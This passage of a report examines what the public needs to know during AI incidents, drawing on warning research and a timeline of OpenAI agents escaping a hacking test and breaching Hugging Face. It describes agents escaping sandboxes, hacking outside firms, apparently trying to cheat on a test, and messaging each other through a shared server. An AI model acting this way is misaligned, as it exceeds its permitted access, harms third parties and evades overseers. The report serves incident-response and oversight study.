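# What the Public Needs to Know in Real Time During an AI Incident

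## What is an AI incident, and who finds out first?

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour, failure or misuse of an AI system causes harm or loss of control. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Both became regular news in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that over the summer their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). In the best-known case, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

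Those four companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. US state laws define frontier developers by the computing power used in training, and sometimes by revenue too. Much of what these companies now test is agents, which are models that can use tools to run commands, browse the web or spend money without a person approving each step. Some agents may come to operate cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment controlled by software, such as a power grid or a pipeline. A fault in such a system can cut off power or water to people who have never used an AI product.

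### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

Much of the current vocabulary for AI incidents comes from a workshop that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency, held on 14 May 2026. The opening talk, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), distinguished attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, from "AI-induced incidents", in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm.

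Some AI incidents begin with a person who means harm. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state was using the company's Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic published an account in November.

An AI incident can happen without anyone intending harm. In 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after flying. The airline's policy did not allow this, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the company to compensate him. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes an analysis of 169 incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The data end before capable chatbots and agents arrived and cover only incidents reported in the media, so they are a poor guide to the current mix of accidents and attacks.

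Loss of control is the newest kind of AI incident. In May 2026, Google's Gemini models got onto the open internet during a test by the security firm Irregular and hacked into the servers of three companies. The test was apparently misconfigured (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*), and Gemini reportedly took no information. Google learned of the hacks at the end of July and thought they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The public read about them in the third week of September, after the Wall Street Journal got hold of the story.

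US agencies now have a formal term for this, an "SI control incident". It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidelines from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI. In such an incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or safeguards the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The rules may be implicit, and an agent that exploits someone's configuration mistake still counts, so the Gemini case seems to fit even though people made the first error. An agent that obeys a prompt injection (instructions that an attacker has hidden in text the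 agent reads) does not count, because the attacker instructed it.

The right label therefore depends on why the agent acted, which a victim usually cannot see. A company that finds an intruder in its network may see the same traces whether a spy is directing the agent, a prompt injection has redirected it, or a faulty test has let it reach outside systems.

Ordinary cybersecurity definitions do not settle what counts as an AI incident either. NIST's general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, uses the federal legal definition of an incident as an event that jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority", or that violates law or security policy. An agent that wrecks files its operator allowed it to edit did have authority, so the first part of the definition does not cover it. Anthropic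 and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The part about policy violations would cover some of these cases, but only where a policy forbids what the agent did.

NSA (2026) announced the guidelines and described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". The guidelines' own definition is wider and includes events that affect nobody outside the company. Those events, and most near misses, have no victim to raise the alarm, so if the developer misses one or keeps quiet, nobody else is likely to hear of it.

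### Perceiving, understanding, projecting

People can be aware of an incident to different degrees. The standard account of these degrees is the three-level model of situational awareness developed by Mica Endsley, an American engineer and former Chief Scientist of the US Air Force. The first level, perception, is knowing what is happening. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* illustrates it with a pilot reading altitude and heading. The second level, comprehension, is fitting such readings together to understand what they mean. The third, projection, is judging what will happen next if nobody acts. Each level depends on the ones below it.

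Suppose a test machine is sending traffic to an unfamiliar address. Perception is an engineer noticing the traffic. Comprehension is her realising that it comes from an agent attacking another company, not from a routine software update. Projection is her judging that the agent will reach customer records by morning, and that switching off one machine will not help if the agent already has passwords that work elsewhere.

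The medical study *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces Endsley's list of errors, which can occur at every level. Perception can fail because the data did not exist or were hard to pick out, or because nobody was watching. People fail to comprehend when they have a wrong or incomplete mental model, or when they rely too heavily on default values. One reason they fail to project is that they assume the current trend will continue.

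AI systems make several of these errors more likely. Two abstracts from the May workshop, collected in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, describe failures of perception. James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike called AI infrastructure "ephemeral" and "often unlogged", and Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services warned that a silent drift in a model's behaviour may not set off conventional alerts. Both men run incident-response teams at companies that sell security services, and their abstracts give no figures. Problems of comprehension are better established. It is hard to trace a model's visible behaviour back to its cause, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) links this difficulty to the unsolved problem of explaining how models reach their outputs.

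Different people also reach different levels. Hospital staff may perceive that their booking system is failing without knowing why. The developer may have logs that would explain the failure but not have looked at them.

### Sharing, reporting, response and disclosure

Four activities move information from those who have it to those who do not. At the NIST workshop, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, complained that people use the names of three of them interchangeably and so risk building mechanisms that do not suit their purpose. Those three are the first rows of the table below and come from his slides, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The fourth is public disclosure, which the slides do not include and which here means a statement about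 an event that anyone can read.

| Activity | Purpose | When | Who tells whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Continuously | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society tell one another |
| Incident reporting | Awareness and oversight | After the incident, within a set period | Usually a company tells an authority |
| Incident response | Containing the incident and repairing the damage | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Internal teams and affected parties tell one another |
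| Public disclosure | Letting anyone know | At any time, or never | A company, an authority or a journalist tells everyone |

Incident response is the only one of the Forum's three activities that happens in real time, and the general public has no part in it. Incident reporting comes afterwards by definition, and the reports go only to a government office. A company could fully comply with a reporting law and the public would still learn nothing during the emergency, unless that office chose to inform them.

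Meserole also warns in the slides against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. The Forum represents companies that would have to meet the deadlines, so its request for more time deserves some suspicion, but its point about the ability to respond seems right regardless of that interest.

### From the alert to the public

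The first sign of an AI incident is usually a monitoring alert inside a company. At frontier developers, the monitor is typically another AI system. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI to watch their models in test environments because there was too much data for people to sift through, Johnson reported. In their October guidelines, the agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

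The alert goes from the monitor to on-call staff, who decide whether it is real. If it is, a crisis manager takes over. In *Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw described how she does this job at Google. She assembles the response teams, notifies executives and other key people, and keeps one document, updated in real time, as the agreed source of truth. So a well-run company may have a running account of the emergency from early on, but nobody outside the company can read it.

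Company leadership then decides whether to halt the system. Lawyers judge whether the event meets the reporting threshold, the conditions under which the law requires a report. The affected parties find out next, then the authorities, and finally the public. NIST, NSA and CISA list their reporting practices in the same order.

Real incidents often start elsewhere on the path. The Gemini hacks happened in an outside firm's test. Victims sometimes notice first, which is presumably why the October guidelines advise companies to set up channels for reports from affected third parties. When several organisations are involved in one system, it may be unclear which of them should report an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice about the findings of the May meeting, still lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers (the organisations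 that put a model into use) and users as something to clarify. There is also no agreed severity scale. The three agencies advise each company to set its own scores and leave a common approach to future work, so how serious an incident must be to wake an executive varies from firm to firm. Preparation looks weaker still outside the AI industry. In *Thought for the week* (2026), Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on cyber incidents, suggests that not many organisations have updated their crisis plans for AI.

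### The four delays

Each stage of the path has its own delay. The detection delay runs from the start of the event until someone responsible notices it. The attribution delay runs from then until they establish which system or actor caused it. The reporting delay is the wait until an authority is formally notified, and the publication delay is the wait until anyone can read about it. The order can vary, since a company can report an event it does not yet understand, and a newspaper can publish before any authority knows.

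In the Gemini case, Google took two to three months to find out, and the public found out about seven weeks after that. According to Johnson, many company researchers think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes took place over the summer of 2026. This is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, most of those escapes have still not been detected.

Laws mostly target the reporting delay, and a hypothetical example shows how much that can achieve. On day 0, an agent escapes from a test and begins altering appointments in a hospital's booking system. After noticing the incident, the developer takes five days to establish that its own agent is responsible. The legal reporting period starts then, and the developer uses all of it. The authority warns the hospital on the day it receives the report and tells the public ten days later. The hospital keeps backups for 14 days,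 so it can restore the correct appointments only if it is warned by day 14. The example compares reporting deadlines of 15 days and one day. California's law contains both, with the shorter one for imminent danger to life.

| | Developer notices | Developer identifies its agent | Authority and hospital know | Public knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow detection, 15-day deadline | Day 40 | Day 45 | Day 60 | Day 70 |
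| Slow detection, 1-day deadline | Day 40 | Day 45 | Day 46 | Day 56 |
| Fast detection, 15-day deadline | Day 1 | Day 6 | Day 21 | Day 31 |
| Fast detection, 1-day deadline | Day 1 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Day 17 |

If detection is slow, cutting the deadline from 15 days to one brings the warning forward by two weeks but doesn't help the hospital, whose good backups disappeared a month earlier. Fast detection saves 39 days, but with the 15-day deadline the warning still arrives a week too late. Saving the appointments takes both fast detection and the one-day deadline. The developer could also have phoned the hospital on day 6, with or without a deadline.

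The patients do worse, because even in the best case they hear on day 17, when anyone with an appointment in the first two weeks has lost the chance to check it. "Ring the hospital to confirm your appointment" would have been enough for them, and the hospital could have said that as soon as it noticed the bookings were wrong. Patients didn't need the name of the agent, the cause, or anything else that took the developer five days to work out. The hospital needed to know the date the tampering began, so that it could choose a clean backup. The authority needed to know whether the same agent had got into other hospitals. Each had a different amount of time in which the information was useful. The question to ask about any real incident, and any law about incidents, is which facts must reach whom in time for them to act.

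## What do people need to be told in the first hours of a crisis?

Social scientists have been studying warnings for more than 70 years, mostly warnings about storms, floods and industrial accidents. Two of them, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, drew the findings together in 1990 and arrived at five things that a public warning should contain. Sutton, Vos and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages*, define them roughly like this:

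- Source: who is issuing the warning.
- Hazard: what the threat is and what it could do.
- Location: which places and which people are at risk.
- Time: when to start taking action, and how long there is to do it.
- Guidance: what to do to be safer.

Mileti and Sorensen also asked for wording that is specific, consistent, clear, accurate and certain. The certainty applies to the advice, so officials can provide it even when they know very little about the incident. The hospital with the altered appointments, for example, can tell patients without hedging to ring before they travel.

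Most real warnings leave out at least one of the five contents. US authorities can send Wireless Emergency Alerts, short texts that reach phones across a chosen area. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found all five contents in only 8.5% of them. Early alerts were limited to 90 characters, and the limit is now 360. The extra room evidently helped, but according to FEMA, the US emergency management agency, only 21.1% of the 360-character alerts were complete, compared with 2.9% of the 90-character ones.

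Part of the explanation may be that nobody checks whether senders can write a good alert. *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (Sutton, 2025), which was testimony to Congress, pointed out that only one person in each alerting organisation has to take a two-hour online course, and that a message containing only the word "test" passes the monthly proficiency check. Sutton runs a business that trains alert writers, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but the figures suggest she is right about the problem.

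### How people decide whether to act

Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, describe what happens between the arrival of a warning and any action. People first have to receive the message, pay attention to it and understand it. A tornado warning for Saragosa, Texas, went out on an English-language radio station and missed the residents who listened to Spanish-language ones. Those who do understand a warning typically work through five questions:

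1. Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?
2. Do I need to protect myself?
3. What could I do?
4. Which option is best?
5. Do I have to do it now?

Few people go through every step in order, and a very credible source can sometimes get them to act at once. But someone who can't answer one of the questions will usually stop and look for more information. They ring relatives, turn on the news, or check whether the neighbours are packing the car. Researchers call this milling. It is sensible and spreads the warning to people who hadn't heard it, but it takes time. Lindell and Perry warn that an ambiguous message can keep people searching until it is too late to protect themselves.

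Guidance can be ambiguous even when it looks simple. Authorities who find contamination in the water supply often advise people to boil their drinking water. Lindell and Perry note that authorities tend not to explain whether this also applies to ice, brushing teeth, rinsing vegetables or washing dishes, and may forget to mention bottled water as an alternative. Each omission sends people back to milling, where they look for more information before acting.

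The model describes typical behaviour, and its two creators concede that it is still not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves. It is useful here because it turns the vague aim of informing the public into a list of questions that a message can be checked against.

### Short alerts and long ones

*Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports eight experiments with 2,167 people, most of them in California. Participants read alerts about an invented disaster, such as a radiation release, a gunman or a tsunami, then rated how well they understood the alert and what they would do. One experiment bears on how much the first message should contain. It compared a standard 90-character alert with improved versions of three lengths. The table gives the share of readers who scored above the median on each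 measure. Lower is better in the last column, which measures milling (looking for more information before acting).

| Alert | Understood it and could decide | Felt personally at risk | Would look for more information first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 characters | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| Improved, 90 characters | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| Improved, 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| Improved, 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 29% |

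Lengthening a message from 90 to 140 characters didn't help, but lengthening it to 1,380 characters, a little over 200 words, did. Bean and colleagues think this is because people need enough detail about exactly what to do, which takes space. They don't think there is anything special about 1,380 characters.

In another experiment, they removed one part of the alert at a time. Without the guidance, 17% of readers scored above the median for understanding how to protect themselves, compared with 52% of those who read the complete alert, and milling rose from 46% to 66%. Without the description of the hazard, the share who understood the risk well fell from 55% to 33%. The source, location and time mattered less, but it would be rash to drop them, because the effect of an omission depends on the hazard. Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026) found this in *Content Mapping*, when they left out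 each part in turn from warnings about wildfires and chemical releases.

The tsunami experiment by Sutton and colleagues is less favourable to long messages. The researchers showed each of 401 people one of four warnings. Those who got a single 140-character text rated their understanding at 4.27 on a six-point scale, against 4.95 for a rewritten long version, and found the text less helpful for deciding what to do. But they were no more inclined to seek confirmation before acting. The long version worked about as well when it was split into eleven short texts.

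The evidence that fuller warnings help people understand is fairly good, but the evidence that they get people to act sooner is mixed. It is also limited because participants were somewhere safe, imagining a disaster. Bean and colleagues partly addressed this by surveying people who had been through a severe flood in Boulder, Colorado. The more information residents had received about when the flood would arrive, the sooner they began to avoid the areas at risk. More than a quarter of those who got an alert on their phone thought it was meant for somebody else.

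Two recent experiments support sending complete messages in plain language. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings about five hazards, including blackouts and infectious disease. People understood and believed standardised complete messages more than the kind authorities send now, and were more confident that they could do what was necessary. *Improving AMBER Alerts* (Cain, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) studied notices about abducted children and found that few participants clicked on a link in the message. If a company puts the essential facts on a status page and sends everybody the link, most people will probably not read them.

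### Being first and being right

The main US handbook on the subject is *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* (*CERC*, 2018), from CDC, the federal public health agency. It has six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. CDC wants communicators to be first because people often keep preferring the source they heard first, and to promote action because a useful task calms anxiety and gives people some sense of control.

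The earliest facts in an emergency are often wrong, but a statement can be both early and correct if it admits that the cause is unknown. CDC counts "what is not known" as part of the accurate information, along with what the organisation is doing to find out. A statement that guesses at the cause may turn out to be neither credible nor useful. In a separate checklist, *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, CDC also tells spokespeople not to over-reassure and to explain their process for learning more.

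The handbook lists five pitfalls: mixed messages from different experts, public power struggles, information released late, a paternalistic attitude, and rumours left unanswered. Mixed messages and power struggles look especially likely in an AI incident, because it could easily involve a developer, a company that deployed the model, a cloud provider, a victim and two or three agencies.

The CDC calls its framework evidence-based, and its advice to give people something to do fits well with the experiments on alerts. Principles such as respect are much harder to test than the length of a text message, and the case for them rests more on experience.

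### Six questions for the first statement

The research so far points to six questions that a first public statement should answer:

| Question | What the answer is mainly for | What a hospital with a corrupted booking system could say |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and is it continuing? | Protection and judgement | "Some appointments in our system are wrong. This may still be happening." |
| Who is affected? | Protection | "Anyone with an appointment in the next two weeks." |
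| What should people do now? | Protection | "Ring us to confirm before you travel. Come to the emergency department as usual." |
| What is not known? | Judgement | "We don't know the cause, or whether anyone has read patient records." |
| Who is in charge? | Judgement | "Our operations director is leading the response and will answer questions." |
| When is the next update? | Protection and judgement | "We will publish an update at 4 p.m., even if we have nothing new." |

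People need information to protect themselves from harm in the next hours or days. They also need it to judge whether the people in charge are handling the emergency well, whether to keep trusting a company or using its product, and whether to demand that a government step in.

The first three questions cover four of Mileti and Sorensen's contents: hazard, location, time and guidance. "Is it continuing?" is listed separately because a cyberattack or a malfunctioning agent, unlike a tornado, can go on for weeks without outsiders being able to tell. "Who is in charge?" expands the source, since the organisation that sends a message may not be the one that can stop the problem. The admission of what is not known and the promise of updates both come from CDC. A fixed time for the next update helps because people who know they will hear more at four o'clock have less reason to spend the afternoon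 milling. If the update doesn't come, they have reason to doubt whoever promised it.

The list leaves out which AI system caused the incident, because the hospital's patients can protect themselves without knowing. If other people are running the same system and ought to switch it off, they need to be told as soon as anyone knows. Everyone else needs the answer only to judge the incident, so it can wait a few hours or days without anyone getting hurt. It should still come out before the public loses interest, because by then some of the decisions it bears on will have been made.

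### Does bad news cause panic?

Officials and executives often hesitate to speak early because they fear the public will panic. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who began studying panic in the early 1950s, found that it was rare. By panic he meant fear so acute that people lose self-control and flee without regard for others. He and later disaster researchers mostly saw people looking after their families, helping strangers and trying to find out what was going on. Lindell and Perry agree that panic seldom happens, and add that when people respond badly in disasters, the usual reason is poor information rather than poor thinking.

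*Elites and Panic* (2008), by the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess, describes three ways in which panic involves those in power: elites fear that the public will panic, elites can cause panic, and elites can panic themselves. Emergency plans rarely address the last possibility. A belief in public panic also does damage when nobody panics, because it gives officials a respectable reason to keep quiet.

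The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a hard case for this view. A reactor partly melted down there on 28 March 1979. Two days later, Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant, a few thousand people, to leave. About 144,000 people living within 15 miles left, according to a telephone survey by Cynthia Flynn for the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

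People did far more than the authorities recommended, but they didn't panic in Quarantelli's sense. They packed, collected their children and drove to stay with friends or relatives, often a long way off, and most came home within days. They also had sensible reasons. In Flynn's survey, more than four in five evacuees gave confusing information as one reason for leaving, and many wanted to get out before a forced evacuation blocked the roads. The governor's advice was hard to interpret. If a house four miles from the plant was unsafe for a four-year-old, its owners might well wonder whether it was safe for a seven-year-old.

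That October, a commission appointed by President Carter and led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, found that neither the utility nor the NRC had a plan for informing the public about an accident. Official sources were often confused or ignorant of the facts, and the news coverage reflected this. The utility was slow to confirm bad news, and within three days it had lost its credibility with officials and the press.

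The commission's account of the Friday morning shows how people can perceive a fact correctly and still fail to comprehend it. NRC staff in Maryland heard of a radiation reading of 1,200 millirems an hour. The reading was real, but a helicopter crew had taken it directly above the plant. It happened to match a figure the staff had just calculated for ground level outside the site, so they took it as confirmation and recommended an evacuation. Over the weekend the NRC worried publicly, and again mistakenly, that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. The commission observed that the correction never really got through to the public.

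The commission's staff counted more reassuring statements than alarming ones in the coverage, and the commission did not find that reporters had stirred up fear. The commission named mental distress as the accident's main effect on health, and concluded that the quality of the information people get affects both that distress and their willingness to follow official guidance. Things improved after the White House sent Harold Denton of the NRC to the site, where he became the main source of technical information.

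One accident can't show how many people would have stayed at home if the information had been better, but it does suggest that the usual fear of panic is slightly wrong. People are unlikely to lose control, but they may well do much more than the authorities advise, particularly when the authorities contradict one another. Disaster sociologists can be too quick to dismiss this problem by defining panic narrowly, because a hundred thousand people driving on the same road will cause a traffic jam even if they are calm.

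In the tsunami experiment, the long message that people understood best also frightened them most. Its readers scored 5.13 out of 7 for fear, compared with 4.41 for readers of the single short text. The fear did not stop them from feeling better able to decide what to do, though Sutton and colleagues did not measure whether it helped.

### Does admitting uncertainty destroy trust?

The fourth question on the checklist makes many spokespeople nervous. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the live BBC News website. Participants read a fact, such as an unemployment or migration figure, with or without an indication that the number was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but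 their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words ("it could be somewhat higher or lower"). A numerical range barely reduced trust. John Kerr, van der Bles and others found a similar pattern in a larger international survey in 2023.

The kind of uncertainty people hear about seems to matter. In a 2020 review of experiments on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that technical uncertainty, such as an error range, generally had neutral or positive effects, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. This fits with the CDC's warning about mixed messages and with what happened at Three Mile Island.

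All of this concerns people calmly reading about statistics. In an emergency, today's statement is also likely to look wrong tomorrow. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment closer to those conditions. They showed 328 British adults either a confident or an uncertain version of a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, then gave everyone conflicting information. Those who had read the confident version lost more trust, by about a third of a standard deviation, and became less willing to have the vaccine.

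That is a modest effect from one small experiment, but I expect it to matter more in a fast-moving incident, where new facts may contradict the first statement several times in a day. Admitting uncertainty does a little harm immediately, but less than hiding it does once the facts change, as they nearly always will in the first hours of an AI incident. The van der Bles results also suggest that, if the company can honestly give a range, "between 200 and 900 accounts" is better than "an unknown number of accounts".

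### False alarms

A company that speaks early will sometimes be wrong. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people in Hawaii received a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile, which told them to seek shelter immediately and said it was not a drill. A state employee had sent it during an exercise that he apparently mistook for a real emergency. The alert included the hazard, the place and roughly what to do, but not a source or any indication of how long people had.

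State officials confirmed with the military within a few minutes that there was no missile. The agency posted this on Twitter at 8:20, but the correction did not reach phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Nobody had prepared a message for cancelling a false alarm, so staff had to write one and work out how to send it. Of the four delays, detection and attribution were almost zero, and publication accounted for nearly all of the 38 minutes. A template written in advance would have removed most of the publication delay.

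Researchers at CDC later reviewed about 14,500 tweets from that morning. While the alarm was on, people mostly tried to make sense of it, passed it on, looked for confirmation and expressed fear. This is what Lindell and Perry describe as milling, and the tweets showed little sign of anything worse. After the correction, people began to complain that they hadn't known what to do and that they couldn't trust the authorities to handle the next alert.

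Researchers have long disputed whether such mistrust makes people ignore later warnings, known as the "cry wolf" effect. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied US tornado records from 1986 to 2004 and found that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people than expected. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found little sign of the effect among coastal residents in the Carolinas. Officials in South Carolina had ordered evacuations for two hurricanes in one summer, and both missed the state. Most people did not take the second order less seriously because of the first false alarm.

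The hazards may account for the difference. People can follow a hurricane on television for days and see that it nearly hit. A tornado warning comes with little notice, and when nothing happens there is often no explanation. In a laboratory study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people decided whether to salt a town's roads using advice from a computer that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly reducing the rate of false alarms did not noticeably change whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. Stating the uncertainty may therefore also help keep people following warnings despite false alarms.

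Authorities can also lose their audience by sending people too many alerts that don't concern them. Sutton told Congress that Texas, which issues more AMBER Alerts than any other state and routinely sends them statewide, also has the highest share of people who have turned off their phone alerts. She cautioned that nobody knows whether alert fatigue is the reason. If it is, people who turn off alerts because of one authority will also miss warnings from the others.

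The evidence supports warning people before an incident is certain and telling them how likely the danger is. It also supports limiting the warning to the people it concerns, writing a correction in advance, and explaining afterwards why the alarm was reasonable or how the mistake happened.

### What may not carry over to AI

Nearly everything above comes from hazards with a location that can be mapped, which an AI incident may not have. An agent that tampers with appointments could affect one hospital in each of thirty cities, and the people at risk would be those with a booking in a particular system on particular dates. Bean and colleagues found that adding a map to a 90-character alert raised the share of people who felt personally at risk from 48% to 64%, but only if the map marked the reader's own position. A map showing only the danger area did not help (43%). The equivalent for an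 AI incident would be a way to tell each person whether their own account, device or appointment is affected, rather than a general announcement that "some customers" may have a problem.

AI incidents are also unfamiliar, and short messages work poorly for unfamiliar hazards. In the same series of experiments, 51% of people who read a 90-character tsunami alert scored above the median for understanding, compared with 28% for a radiation alert of the same length. At 1,380 characters, the figures were 74% and 62%. People already know roughly what a tsunami is and that they should get away from the sea. Few know the equivalent about an AI agent loose in a payments system, so the message has to tell them. Lindell and Perry point out that people can't see or smell radiation, and the same is true of an AI incident. People can't confirm either kind of warning by looking outside, so they must rely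 on other people's messages, some of which may be fake.

The most serious gap is that, in an AI incident, there may be no protective action to recommend. In the experiments, guidance did more than any other content to help people understand how to protect themselves and to reduce milling, the search for more information before acting. But customers cannot get back company records that an agent has copied, and only engineers can stop an agent that is spreading between data centres. In such cases, "there is nothing you need to do at the moment" is still guidance. It answers the question that would otherwise keep people searching, provided that it is true and the next update comes when promised.

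Some protective actions become dangerous when everyone takes them. The extra evacuees at Three Mile Island mainly spent some days away from home. But if a bank announced that an AI system had been altering balances, each customer might sensibly withdraw their money, and together they could cause the collapse of a bank whose records were repairable. Disaster sociology is less helpful here, because customers can cause a bank run without panicking. The bank's announcement would have to include a reason to wait, such as a guarantee that the bank will restore every balance.

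False alarms would also be harder to explain than they are with hurricanes. When a hurricane turns out to sea, satellite pictures show the public that the storm was real. If engineers shut down an agent an hour before it would have done serious damage, the public sees no damage, just as it would if the engineers had been wrong. To keep its credibility for the next warning, the company would have to publish enough of its logs for outsiders to tell a near miss from a mistake.

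## What did the public learn, and when, about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for a way to cheat on the test. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers have since published long accounts, so we can work out who knew what on most days of that summer. The agents got into Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July. The public got its first notice 5 days later, learned that OpenAI was responsible after 10 days, and got a full account after 46.

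The table uses the same count, and the "official" in it is someone who received no private briefings. Some real officials knew more, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July.

| Date | Event | What an affected customer could know | What an official could know | What an ordinary reader could know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to 6 July | OpenAI staff see several warning signs | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
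| 11–13 July (days 0–2) | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 16 July (day 5) | Hugging Face publishes a notice | They should replace their access tokens, and Hugging Face might contact them | An unidentified AI agent had attacked a major AI platform | The same |
| 19–20 July (days 8–9) | OpenAI receives an alert, then finds the link to Hugging Face | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new |
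| 21 July (day 10) | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | The agents wanted test answers | Which company to question | Who did it and apparently why, but not when |
| 27–28 July (days 16–17) | Hugging Face publishes a timeline, and OpenAI discloses that its agents used accounts on four other services | The agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test | The exact dates of the attack, and that it involved other services | The same |
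| 5 August (day 25) | OpenAI gives a talk at Black Hat, a security conference | Little new | The trouble had begun in May, and the agents had also broken into OpenAI | The same, once the video came out the next day |
| 26 August (day 46) | OpenAI and outside researchers publish full reports | What the agents took from Hugging Face, in detail | Which warnings OpenAI's staff had seen and what they did about them | About 700 agents had taken part |

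### The warnings inside OpenAI

The public learned of the early warnings mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared server, and internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

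The agents kept going until they overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The company believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

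OpenAI's staff perceived much of what was happening but lacked comprehension, in Endsley's sense of fitting the facts together, partly because different people held different facts. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May, or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security flaw in a piece of software and fixed the flaw. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

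The security incident of 5 July came six days before the agents got into Hugging Face. At that stage, OpenAI knew of no victim, and hardly any company would publish a notice about a server it had just repaired. A warning to other AI developers would have been more realistic than a public notice.

### Hugging Face's first notice

Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday 13 July and told the public on Thursday. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) answers the six questions fairly well for a first statement. It describes what happened, says the company had removed the intruder, and recommends that users replace their access tokens (digital keys that let a program act on a user's behalf) and check their accounts for recent activity. It also says Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack and was still assessing whether any customer data was involved.

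The notice is weaker on the last two questions. It gives an email address but does not name anyone in charge. It includes a promise to contact affected parties but no date for the next update. One commenter asked whether there was a feed for notices about future incidents. Customers waited eleven more days, until the timeline of 27 July, to learn that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and some records of search queries (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

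To investigate the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use leading AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' safety filters blocked much of the work because it looked like hacking. The company switched to a Chinese open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models that refused were Anthropic's. Even so, Hugging Face estimated that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days.

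For the next five days, the public had little information beyond this notice. News coverage such as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) relied on it. An official could also have found the case in a public database of AI incidents run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated 20 July, did not identify the agent's owner either.

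### How OpenAI found out

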